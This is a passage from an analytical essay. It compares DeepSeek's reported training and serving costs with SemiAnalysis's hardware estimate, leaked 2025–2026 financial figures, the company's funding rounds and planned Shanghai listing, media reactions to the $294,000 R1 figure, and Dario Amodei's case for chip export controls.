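The price rise was a partial test of the Bloomberg columnist's argument about demand. The Information reported in *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* that DeepSeek's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by September, up from less than $500 million a few months before. Too few customers left to cancel out the increase. But even outside peak hours, output now cost about 2.3 times as much as before, so revenue could have doubled without any growth in paid use. The columnist was also writing about people who paid nothing, and charging them for the first time would be a much harder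 test than charging developers more.

DeepSeek's actual revenue is now well above the $205 million a year implied by its theoretical daily revenue. Even before the price rise, The Information put annualized revenue at $400 million to $500 million. DeepSeek reached that level more than a year later, with newer models and more paying customers.

### What serving costs reveal about the $6 million

环球网's *DeepSeek知乎披露开源周数据 理论利润率达545%* (2025), a Chinese news report, relays the view of some people in the Chinese AI industry that DeepSeek's week of software releases forcefully answered Western claims that the company deliberately understated its training cost. The released software gives this view some support. It includes code for fast 8-bit arithmetic and for overlapping computation with communication, both of which DeepSeek used to train V3, and other engineers can measure how well the code performs.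 But the cost of serving the models for a day in February 2025 cannot confirm how many hours DeepSeek spent training V3 the year before, because a company could report one honestly and the other dishonestly.

The serving figures do show how much computing serving takes compared with training. A day of serving used 43,536 GPU-hours. At that rate, DeepSeek would use as much chip time in 64 days as in V3's final run, and in less than three and a half days as much as in the reasoning training behind the $294,000 figure. A full year would cost $31.8 million at the same $2 an hour, nearly six times the cost of V3's final run. For a popular model, the final training run is therefore a small part of the computing bill, even before counting the experiments that preceded it.

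The figures also give a minimum for the number of expensive H800 chips DeepSeek had. Serving V3 and R1 to the public took an average of 1,814 chips and a peak of 2,224, and the peak was 176 more than the number in the cluster used to train V3. The serving and training counts can't be added to get a total, because DeepSeek moved nodes between the two tasks and may have used many of the same chips for both.

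## The disclosures against estimates of total spending

DeepSeek used 2,224 H800s to serve its users at the busiest hour. On January 31, 2025, four days after the stock market fall, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips in total, in servers costing about $1.6 billion. That server cost is nearly 300 times the reported cost of V3, and much of the later argument about DeepSeek's total spending starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate.

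### How SemiAnalysis reached $1.6 billion

The estimate begins with a count of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which comes in several versions. US rules have always barred sales of the H100 to China. Nvidia could sell the H800 there until October 2023, and then sold the H20, which is less suited to training but good at running finished models. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The remaining 30,000 would be mostly H20s. DeepSeek also had "orders for many more" H20s, and it is unclear whether the 50,000 includes any chips still on order.

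To the $1.6 billion for servers, the firm added $944 million for operating them.

| Item | Estimate | Average for each of 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $1.6 billion | $32,000 |
| Operation | $944 million | $18,900 |
| Total | $2.54 billion | $50,900 |

These sums and DeepSeek's $5.576 million could both be right, because SemiAnalysis priced the whole fleet's chip time and DeepSeek priced only the part used for V3's final run. If the operating cost covers four years, a common working life for AI servers, 50,000 chips would supply about 1.75 billion GPU-hours at an average cost of $1.45 each. DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour would cover the cost of the whole fleet if the chips were busy 73% of the time. V3's final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.16% of the four-year supply.

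SemiAnalysis was "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, but only "believed" the chip counts. It referred readers to its Accelerator Model for the details. The two sums also exclude salaries. DeepSeek had about 150 employees at the time and, according to SemiAnalysis, allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million.

Other well-known people gave the same number of chips, but their statements add little independent support. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC shortly before the crash that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, as Fortune (2025) reported. Wang called this "my understanding", and SemiAnalysis corrected it because most of the chips in its own count were weaker or slower-linked versions. Amodei had also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews but withdrew the claim in a footnote to his essay. His figure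 of about $1 billion for the chips relies on the same reporting.

### Whose chips they were

High-Flyer, the hedge fund, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, two years before it spun off DeepSeek. Those older-generation chips would be in addition to the 50,000 Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis wrote that the two companies shared the Hopper chips too, in several locations, and used them for trading and for AI research, training and inference. The $1.6 billion estimate therefore covers hardware that both companies used. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much of it High-Flyer used for trading or which company paid.

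Access to chips matters more than ownership in judging what it takes to build a model like V3. DeepSeek could test ideas on thousands of chips without first raising the money to buy them, which a new company without a rich parent could not do. But the cost of chips used mainly for High-Flyer's trading models is unrelated to V3, and the estimate provides no way to subtract it.

DeepSeek's later disclosures contradict two of SemiAnalysis' other suspicions. The firm thought DeepSeek had deliberately left the amount of computing out of the January R1 paper because it would show that the company had more chips than it admitted. SemiAnalysis expected the synthetic training data in particular to require a lot of computing. By DeepSeek's September figures, the reasoning training used only 512 chips, and creating the fine-tuning data cost only $10,000. If those figures are accurate, DeepSeek didn't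 have that reason to leave them out. SemiAnalysis also thought that DeepSeek was serving its models at cost to gain users. That fits the free app, but not the high margin later reported for paid API traffic.

### Testing the estimate against the reported accounts

No figures for DeepSeek's actual spending were public until August 2026, when The Information reported on the company's finances. 智东西 relays The Information's infrastructure figures, which cover renting servers with AI chips and buying chips and other computing equipment. The dollar amounts below use the report's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

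| | 2025 | January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure spending | 1.2 billion yuan ($179 million) | 11 billion yuan ($1.64 billion) |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan ($139 million) | 715 million yuan ($106 million) |

Unnamed people leaked these figures while DeepSeek was negotiating with investors. They do not come from published accounts, and the company did not comment. Chinese reports disagree about which outlet obtained the loss figures. 智东西 credits The Information, while 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, credits Bloomberg.

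DeepSeek's infrastructure spending for 2025, $179 million, was about thirty times the $5.87 million combined cost of the final training runs for V3 and R1. Critics of the $6 million headline were right that final runs are a small part of what DeepSeek spends. But DeepSeek had finished both models by January 20, 2025, so nearly all of the $179 million must have gone on serving users, research and later models, not on developing V3 and R1. Serving alone would have cost $31.8 million for the year at February 2025's rate of GPU use and $2 per GPU-hour.

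The 2025 spending neither confirms nor refutes the $1.6 billion estimate. SemiAnalysis estimated the value of equipment that two companies had accumulated by January 2025, whereas the accounts show what DeepSeek alone spent in 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, $179 million would rent about 10,000 chips for a year. DeepSeek could have spent that on top of a fleet of 50,000 chips or a much smaller one. The similarity between the $1.64 billion for early 2026 and SemiAnalysis' figure is a coincidence, since DeepSeek spent that money at least eleven months after the estimate appeared.

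The net loss is a somewhat better test, because companies normally spread the price of a server over several years of accounts. DeepSeek's 2025 revenue was about 47.5 million yuan, so a loss of 935 million yuan implies recorded costs of roughly 980 million yuan, or $146 million, net of any other income. If DeepSeek had owned $1.6 billion of servers and written them off over five years, they would have added $320 million to its 2025 costs, more than twice that implied total. Either the fleet was much smaller than SemiAnalysis thought, or High-Flyer carried most of it on its own books, or DeepSeek had large other income that offset the cost. The simplest explanation is that High-Flyer owned the servers, since it had paid for everything until then, but the leaked figures are not enough to confirm this.

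The same accounting explains how DeepSeek's loss for January to July 2026 could be smaller than its loss for 2025 even though it spent much more on infrastructure. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against calculating the loss from revenue and infrastructure spending, because they are different kinds of measure. Revenue of 475 million yuan and a loss of 715 million imply recorded costs of about 1.2 billion yuan for the seven months. Unless other income offset larger costs, DeepSeek had not yet recorded more than 9 billion yuan of its infrastructure spending as a cost. Most of that spending was probably on equipment. Written off over five years, the equipment would add almost 2 billion yuan a year to DeepSeek's costs, twice the total costs it recorded in 2025.

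### New investors and the planned listing

DeepSeek could not have paid such bills from revenue. It first took money from outside investors in June 2026, in a round that raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). According to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026), the founder, Liang Wenfeng, personally supplied about 20 billion of that. The internet company Tencent put in about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund put in about 5 billion. A second round followed almost immediately. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that it closed in October at $15 billion, nearly double the original target.

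Together the two rounds come to more than $22 billion. DeepSeek planned to spend money from the second on its own data centers and more AI chips, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), which also mentions reports that the company is designing its own chip. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis argued that Anthropic would not need to raise billions if the tens of millions it spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet were its total cost. That argument now also applies to DeepSeek, but it concerns what the company needs for its next models. The size of a funding round in 2026 doesn't show what V3 cost in 2024.

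A stock market listing could replace the leaks with audited accounts. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), Reuters reported on September 9, 2026, that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, a Chinese investment bank, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. 杨 (2026) explains in *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* that before a company can apply to list in mainland China, a bank normally has to register a period of "tutoring" for it. CITIC had begun examining DeepSeek's business by the time of the Reuters report, but 金融界 reported that they had not yet signed the formal tutoring agreement.

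In July, DeepSeek was aiming to finish its financial statements by the end of December and apply to list around the turn of the year. It had not published a prospectus by early December 2026. A prospectus would normally describe dealings with related companies, which for DeepSeek should include High-Flyer. The Shanghai exchange's June guidance also requires AI companies applying under its standard for unprofitable firms to disclose their number of users and how heavily customers use their models, according to 字母榜. Those numbers would help separate the cost of serving users from the cost of research.

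### What commentators made of the $294,000

Commentators in September 2025 did not have these accounts, and many treated the new R1 figure as the cost of the entire model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* reported that the model took $294,000 and 512 chips to train. The Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *China's DeepSeek Says Its Hit AI Model Cost Just $294,000 To Train* compared the figure with the much higher ones reported for American rivals and predicted a new debate over China's place in AI.

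ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* drew the strongest conclusion. It cited OpenAI head Sam Altman's estimate that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) cost more than $100 million, and Amodei's 2024 prediction that a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion. It said DeepSeek's paper had "completely shot down" Amodei's prediction and that peer review appeared to have vindicated the company.

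ITPro mentioned the roughly $6 million for the base model, and its argument does not depend on the smaller number. Even $5.87 million is only about a seventeenth of $100 million. If a follower can match an expensive model a few months later for that price, the company that built the expensive one may never earn its money back. That is a problem for American developers and their investors, regardless of how much DeepSeek spent on research.

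DeepSeek's figures do not show that the American companies wasted their money. Altman made the remark in 2023. If training costs fall fourfold each year, the rate Amodei and SemiAnalysis both use, a model that cost $100 million in early 2023 would cost about $6 million two years later, close to what DeepSeek reported. Amodei's $100 billion was a forecast for the largest future models, so matching existing models for less money cannot disprove it. The referees had not audited the costs, so peer review could not confirm them.

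Other outlets, including Scientific American, pointed out that the figure leaves out the base model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* added that estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. These estimates cover different kinds of spending. Epoch AI's check of the GPU-hours shows that the final run cannot have cost anywhere near $100 million. A total in the tens of millions has to include the experiments before that run, and a total of several hundred million would have to include several years of research or the purchase of chips also used for other projects.

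The $294,000 figure is useful as the cost of adding reasoning to an existing base model. Anyone can download V3-Base, so another team could start from it without first spending the $5.6 million. The two main runs would take less than twelve days on 512 rented H800s. A well-funded university group or a small company could afford that, but could not easily afford to train a base model the size of V3-Base.

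A team that tried it would still need engineers who can run a 671-billion-parameter model across 64 servers, a large set of questions with checkable answers, and money for failed attempts. It might also find a cheaper way, since R1 is public and smaller models can be trained on its answers. In either case, the saving depends on some company continuing to pay for strong base models and release them for free.

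### Amodei's case for export controls

Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay that DeepSeek's cheap models were no reason to relax US controls on chip exports. He wrote that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training, so when costs fall, companies train better models instead of saving the money. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. A Chinese company training one good model on 2,048 chips does not change that requirement, so in his view the number of chips China could obtain would still determine whether it kept up.

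DeepSeek's later figures support several parts of Amodei's argument. He had guessed that R1's training was cheap because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. DeepSeek's $294,000 falls between those amounts. He also warned that this stage would become more expensive as companies scaled it up, so the figure reflects what the method cost at the very start. The reported accounts fit his claim about savings even better. DeepSeek, the company most famous for efficiency, spent about 100 million yuan a month on infrastructure in 2025 and nearly 1.6 billion a month in the first seven months of 2026.

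Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies looks weaker now. He also wrote that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of resources than they were. He based this on its 50,000 chips, which he guessed to be within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. Infrastructure spending of $179 million in 2025 is hard to reconcile with that, unless High-Flyer was paying for far more. The gap was certainly large by 2026. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $5.7 billion and a gross margin of 39% in the first quarter, which implies direct costs of about $3.5 billion in three months, more than twice what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in seven. Amodei had expected the gap in chips to widen because of export controls. But if DeepSeek already had far less money in early 2025, it achieved more with its resources than he recognized,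 and scarcity may have contributed more to its inventions than he thought.

He also called well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". A lack of money may also prevent it. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." The article summarizes work by the research firm Rhodium Group, which puts China's AI construction at 15% to 20% of the American level. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, expects shortages of finance to be "probably more decisive" than chip controls in the long run.

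That is plausible for DeepSeek. At SemiAnalysis' average of $32,000 per chip, including its server, the $1.64 billion DeepSeek spent in early 2026 would buy about 51,000 chips, far short of a million. The largest Chinese companies can spend much more. Rhodium expects 13 listed firms to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, enough for more than four million chips at that price, or two million if half the money goes to buildings and power. Their AI labs' revenue covers less than 8% of that spending, so they may not be able to sustain it. As long as they can, the supply of advanced chips still limits what they can build, and much of Amodei's argument for controls still holds.
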